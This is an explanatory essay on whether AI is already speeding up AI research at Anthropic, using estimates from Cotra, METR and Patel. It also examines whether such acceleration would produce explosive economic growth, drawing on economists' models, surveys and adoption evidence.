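The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Karpathy's autoresearch run in March is a small example of the loop. His agent cut training time by 11%, about a sixth of a doubling in efficiency, which is a good result for two days' work. But *r* depends on how much more the agent would have found in the next two days, and in the two days after that.

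### Why doubling the pace once is not enough

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much researchers' labour must increase to double the overall pace of AI progress. Researchers improve only the software, while the rest of the progress comes from using more chips for training, so software progress has to become perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress has already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic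 staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Cotra finds these numbers alarming, since they suggest that AI is already doing an enormous amount of useful work. They also suggest steeply diminishing returns, with ten times the labour producing twice the progress.

They let us compare Anthropic with *AI 2027*, whose speed-ups apply only to algorithms. In that scenario, algorithmic progress is 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 times for October 2026 would put Anthropic slightly ahead of the scenario, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that it is several months ahead. But if METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right, the same arithmetic gives a software speed-up of only 1.6 to 1.8, and Anthropic is probably a few months behind.

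Being on schedule in October 2026 doesn't show that *r* is above 1, because a temporary boost can look just like a runaway in its first year. In the earlier example, *r* is 0.5. If AI quadruples research effort in that example and then stops increasing it, the growth rate of software efficiency doubles at once. But by the time efficiency itself has doubled, ideas have become so much harder to find that the growth rate is back where it started.

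Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Companies were then starting to build reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and AI was doing little of the research. Epoch later compared several possible curves in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. On three of its four measures, the best predictor of new data was a pair of straight lines, with one jump in pace and a steady rate after it. A hyperbola, in which progress keeps accelerating, did worse.

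Anthropic's recent progress may be partly a jump of this kind. A LessWrong user found in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that METR's data also fit a single jump with the company's Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, which would still be a substantial acceleration.

Researchers would need to watch several generations of models to tell a boost from a runaway. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point about benchmark trends in general, arguing that one has to estimate, from cycle to cycle, both how much each improvement helps the next and how much harder improvements are becoming. Researchers would also have to separate out the effect of new chips, because *r* describes progress on a fixed stock of chips and Anthropic's stock keeps growing. So far there is about one year of data. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration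 over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

### Why Patel changed his mind

For a year and a half, Patel argued that AI models would be much less useful than they looked because they can't learn on the job as people do. Early in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible. He gives his reasons in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

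He was impressed by the measurements at the AI companies, including Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But progress in mathematics seems to have moved him most. In 2023 the models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research should suit the models even better, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model smarter. A very persistent AI with wide knowledge of neighbouring fields can find many improvements that way without inventing new theory.

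Patel still thinks AI's inability to learn is a real handicap. He says today's models are worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't do his video editor's job. But he no longer thinks AI must overcome this handicap before automating AI research. Models that are unusually good at research could make as much progress in a year as between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects the resulting systems to be much more general.

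He also grants Ord's point that AI has made most of its mathematical progress on proofs and counterexamples, and that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions. A critic, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work in AI research lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game, and in building the data to go with them. Patel accepts that data matter a great deal. A study he helped fund found that better data explain more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs. But those gains came mainly from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other subject. He adds that pretraining has a clear measure of success, namely how well the model predicts text it has never seen.

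That reply works better for pretraining than for skills such as judgement, which are hard to score. METR's finding also covers only well-specified tasks. Even if Patel is right about how soon AI will match the best researchers, his comparison with mathematics is mostly about capability, the less doubtful of Tadepalli's two conditions. It offers little evidence of how quickly the easy improvements in efficiency will run out.

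## Would faster AI research speed up the whole economy?

AI companies make up a small part of the economy, so even runaway progress inside them would raise GDP growth only if the resulting AI did much of the work in the rest of the economy. Patel thinks it would, because he sees AGI as billions of extra workers. Karpathy replied that computers were labour too, and growth carried on as before.

Both could be right, depending on how much of the work machines take over and how heavily the economy still relies on the rest.

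### When one kind of work becomes almost free

Suppose remote work makes up 20% of the economy, the top of Karpathy's range, and AI makes it a hundred times more productive over ten years while all other work stays as it is.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 20 doing remote work and 80 doing everything else, and needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportion, so that more architects' drawings are useless without more builders. If AI lets one person do all the remote work in a fifth of their time, nearly all the remote workers can move to the other jobs, and output rises by about 25%. Spread over ten years, that adds roughly 2 percentage points a year to growth, and almost nothing after that. If the displaced workers can't move, output doesn't rise at all.

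Now suppose people respond to cheap remote work by buying so much more of it that its share of all spending stays at one fifth. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case. Output grows by a factor of 100^0.2, or about 2.5, which adds nearly 10 percentage points to annual growth.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after ten years | Extra growth per year | Most that remote work could ever add |
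|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 25% higher | about 2 points | 25% |
| 0.5 | 49% higher | about 4 points | 56% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.5 times as high | nearly 10 points | no limit |

Many economists have something like the first two rows in mind. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, though they note that published estimates range from below one to above one. An improvement that seems revolutionary to an engineer can therefore look to an economist like a decade of good growth. Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

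Theorists who predict explosive growth usually assume that AI can do nearly all work. If every task became a hundred times more productive, output would rise a hundredfold in all three rows. Karpathy's definition of AGI includes physical work, so the other 80% would not hold back an economy that had AGI in his sense. His forecast makes more sense as a claim that AI will fall short of his definition for a long time.

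### What economists forecast

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He multiplied the share of tasks that companies could profitably hand to AI by the average saving on each, and judged that most of the tasks AI could affect were low-value or ones it could not yet do reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains, but chose different inputs and got an estimate about ten times as high. Both estimates date from the GPT-4 era, so they are poor guides to what today's agents will do.

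Newer forecasts are higher, but most are still close to the old trend. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, the general public and forecasters with strong track records. The median member of each group expected US GDP to grow 2.5% a year, compared with 2% in typical official and private medium-run forecasts.

Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also gave a 14% chance that, by 2030, AI would outperform people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability. Their median growth forecast for that scenario was only 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%.

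That 3.5% is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above. If half of all work became a hundred times more productive, output would roughly double even with fixed proportions. Spread over 25 years, that would add almost 3 percentage points a year to growth. The economists must be assuming that adoption will be slow, or that displaced people will leave the workforce instead of moving to other jobs. They mention slow adoption, and they expect the share of adults in the workforce to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050 in this scenario.

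Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Better measurements of AI research would therefore leave much of the argument about growth unresolved.

Korinek and his co-authors, most of them at Anthropic, describe three scenarios for 2030 without attaching probabilities to them. In the modest one, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI does 4% of the economy's tasks and GDP is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the middle scenario, AI does 12% of tasks and GDP is 8.3% higher. In the extreme one, AI does nearly a third of tasks, GDP is 32% higher, and the economy is growing by 15% a year. In that scenario, unemployment also reaches nearly 12%, and workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

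Almost all the extra growth in the extreme scenario comes after 2027, from AI quickly taking over office work, and the scenario doesn't involve an intelligence explosion. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, and faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 because physical tasks slow the research. They consider this estimate a lower bound, since their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. So growth far above Karpathy's 2% could come from fast adoption alone, although this growth would fade once AI had taken over most of the work it could do.

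Feedback matters more over longer periods. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which automation produces ideas that make further automation possible. They agree with Karpathy that AI continues a centuries-old process. Even if AI follows the historical pattern, growth in their model rises slowly, to 2.5% by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060. This happens only when machines take over the last tasks that people do.

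These dates are rough. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over each year, and they call the measurement "heroic". The historical case still poses a problem for Karpathy's view, because growth rises even when Jones and Tonetti treat AI as business as usual.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep exploding but think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest asking how rich people will be before asking how fast the economy will grow. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, while 16.6% makes people ten times as rich over the same period. They consider 4 to 5% a reasonable baseline, which is more than twice Karpathy's figure even though they are arguing against AI enthusiasts. They have also bet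 that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

### What explosive growth would take

Standard growth theory doesn't rule out double-digit growth. Extra machines normally bring diminishing returns because people have to work alongside them, and there are only so many people. If machines can also do the work people do, this limit disappears.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but that any remaining bottleneck can keep it bounded. Davidson argued in 2021 that fast enough automation would give capital and technology increasing returns on their own, restoring the feedback loop that ended when richer families stopped having more children. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite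 bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Full automation would remove the shortage of workers, but machines would also have to become much more productive for growth to take off. Suppose machines do everything, and $3 worth of machines produces $1 of output a year, roughly the ratio of capital to output in rich countries today. If the economy invests a quarter of its output and 5% of the machines wear out each year, it grows by only about 3% a year. If better technology doubles what the machines produce, growth rises to about 12%, and another doubling raises it to about 28%.

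Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed this literature in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They found three ways AI could raise growth about tenfold: increasing returns, a rapidly expanding AI workforce, and a surge in output from automating many tasks within a short time. They thought most of the nine objections they considered were unlikely to be decisive, but remained unsure about regulation and physical bottlenecks. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if companies develop AI that can broadly replace human labour, which is a much weaker claim than 20% growth in the 2030s.

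Moll and Imas list five things that would all have to happen for growth to reach double digits soon:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

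The condition about spending explains the differences between the rows of the table. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending on remote work falls from 20% of the total to about 2%, so making it even cheaper hardly matters. The condition about buyers is a good reply to Patel's comparison with immigrants, who spend their wages and so create demand for other people's work. AI workers don't, so the owners of AI or the government would have to spend instead. The condition about research seems too strict, because in Anthropic's extreme scenario growth reaches 15% without any explosion in research, at least for a while.

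### Robots that build robots

The researcher Carl Shulman explained to Patel in 2023 how AI could overcome the shortage of physical labour. Before there are many robots, AI could direct workers through phones and headsets, so unskilled people could do skilled work. AI would also design robots and reorganise factories to build them, much as car makers switched to making aircraft in the Second World War. An ordinary car weighs about as much as twenty human-sized robots, so existing industry could make a great many robots. They would then build more factories, power stations and robots, and the economy could grow as fast as this equipment could reproduce itself.

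William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Machines have always needed people to work with them, so adding more machines eventually stopped helping. Robots, humanoid and otherwise, would remove that limit. More factories would also supply more chips and power, relieving the shortage of compute that might otherwise stall AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure this expansion in physical goods because entirely new products make GDP ambiguous.

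The process could stall if something essential can't expand with the rest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines physical tasks, which machines often find harder than reasoning. It defines a task as a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires the economy either to do ever more of that task or to gain ever more from each additional unit of it. If compute is limited, people may keep doing a bottleneck task because automating it costs too much. If compute is unlimited, they would keep doing one only if at least one essential physical task were impossible to automate at any price.

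That is a lot to assume, so physical work is a better reason to expect a long delay than a permanent limit. Robots need mines, energy and land, and economists in the survey pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build.

### How quickly AI could spread

Korinek said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI that can do amazing things has no economic effect if nobody uses it. Karpathy's main reason to expect slow adoption is the "march of nines" he saw at Tesla, where five years of work added perhaps two or three nines of reliability to self-driving. Reliability matters because errors accumulate. If a job has 100 steps and AI gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake only 37% of the time. With one more nine, or 99.9% reliability per step, it succeeds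 90% of the time.

Karpathy expects the same gap between a demonstration and a product wherever mistakes do serious harm, including in software that guards people's personal data. AI can spread much sooner where mistakes matter little. And if AI does the engineering, each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) could come faster than it did at Tesla, even if it still takes the same amount of work.

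Patel pointed out in the interview that the last part of a job that humans still do can become extremely valuable. Wages might rise until AI can do 99% of the job, then collapse when it can do the last 1%. On this view, a long period in which AI seems to replace nobody is weak evidence about what will happen at the end of it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products from it, and getting people and institutions to change how they work. Methods can improve very quickly while the other stages take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

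In September 2026, Narayanan updated the argument with evidence from programming. He says many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. He expects a similar pattern as AI takes over research tasks. He also worries that if all scientists use similar models, their ideas will become more alike, which would slow science as a whole even as each scientist produces more. His software example is a good reason not to equate lines of code with progress. But METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast suggests that the gains can be large where a company reorganises its work around AI.

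Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects adoption to be fast but not instant. He told Patel in February 2026 that AI's abilities are growing at a rapid exponential rate, and that its spread through the economy follows later at another, slowed by companies' security reviews, legal checks and need to retrain staff. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, but not overnight, because experiments take time and institutions move slowly. Moll and Imas report that he thinks AI could push economic growth to 10 or 15% a year. He accepts many of the obstacles Karpathy describes, but thinks they will delay AI's effects by years, while Karpathy expects decades.

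Firms have adopted AI quickly but do not yet rely on it heavily. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

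Some early failures had more to do with how companies used AI than with the technology. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the often-quoted 2025 figure of a 95% failure rate for corporate AI pilots applied to custom-built tools. Pilots based on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful use 40% of the time.

### What the evidence shows so far

Building a data centre raises GDP even if nobody ever finds a good use for it, so the boost from companies' heavy spending on data centres does not by itself show that an explosion has started. If a company spends $10 billion on one, GDP goes up by $10 billion minus the cost of anything imported, which often includes the chips. The next year, the company has to build another to keep GDP at the same level, and a larger one to make it grow. By contrast, when a new tool lets people produce more per hour, the gain continues without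 anyone repeating the investment every year.

So far, there is much clearer evidence of AI investment than of productivity gains from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who completed most of their analysis at the Federal Reserve in June, found that spending on data centres had risen sharply. But most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and its effects on jobs and overall productivity seemed small. Productivity growth had picked up recently, probably for reasons that predate the spread of generative AI.

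Karpathy said call centres were the place to look for early automation, because the work is digital, repetitive and requires little context. He would wait a year or two before drawing conclusions even if companies replaced call centre workers with AI, in case they rehired some of them. Patel replied that there was already evidence of rehiring at companies adopting AI.

AI may already be affecting young workers' employment. As Karger and colleagues report, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% in relative terms after generative AI spread. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Growth also depends on where displaced workers go, since the 25% gain in the worked example requires them to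 move into work that AI can't do.

Today's figures don't rule out a later acceleration, because a fast-growing sector can have little effect on total growth while it is still small. But they are evidence against the idea that very capable AI transforms the economy as soon as it exists.

### Does the explosion question matter?

The economics writer Noah Smith noticed the same gap between AI's abilities and everyday life. In a post on his blog Noahpinion earlier in 2026, he wrote as if the intelligence explosion had already begun, but observed that people still commute, sit in front of computers and collect their pay. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) writes that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts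 that this should be the focus.

There is a good case for his doubt, at least for economic growth. AI that took over office work within a few years could cause a boom and mass unemployment without improving itself any faster. Conversely, a runaway loop of AI research might hardly affect GDP for years if firms were slow to adopt the results.

The most dangerous effects of AI might come before any acceleration in economic growth. Jones warns that the weak links that delay the economic gains could bring the harms forward, because an attacker needs to break only one link. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system long before AI can do enough of the other work to raise growth.
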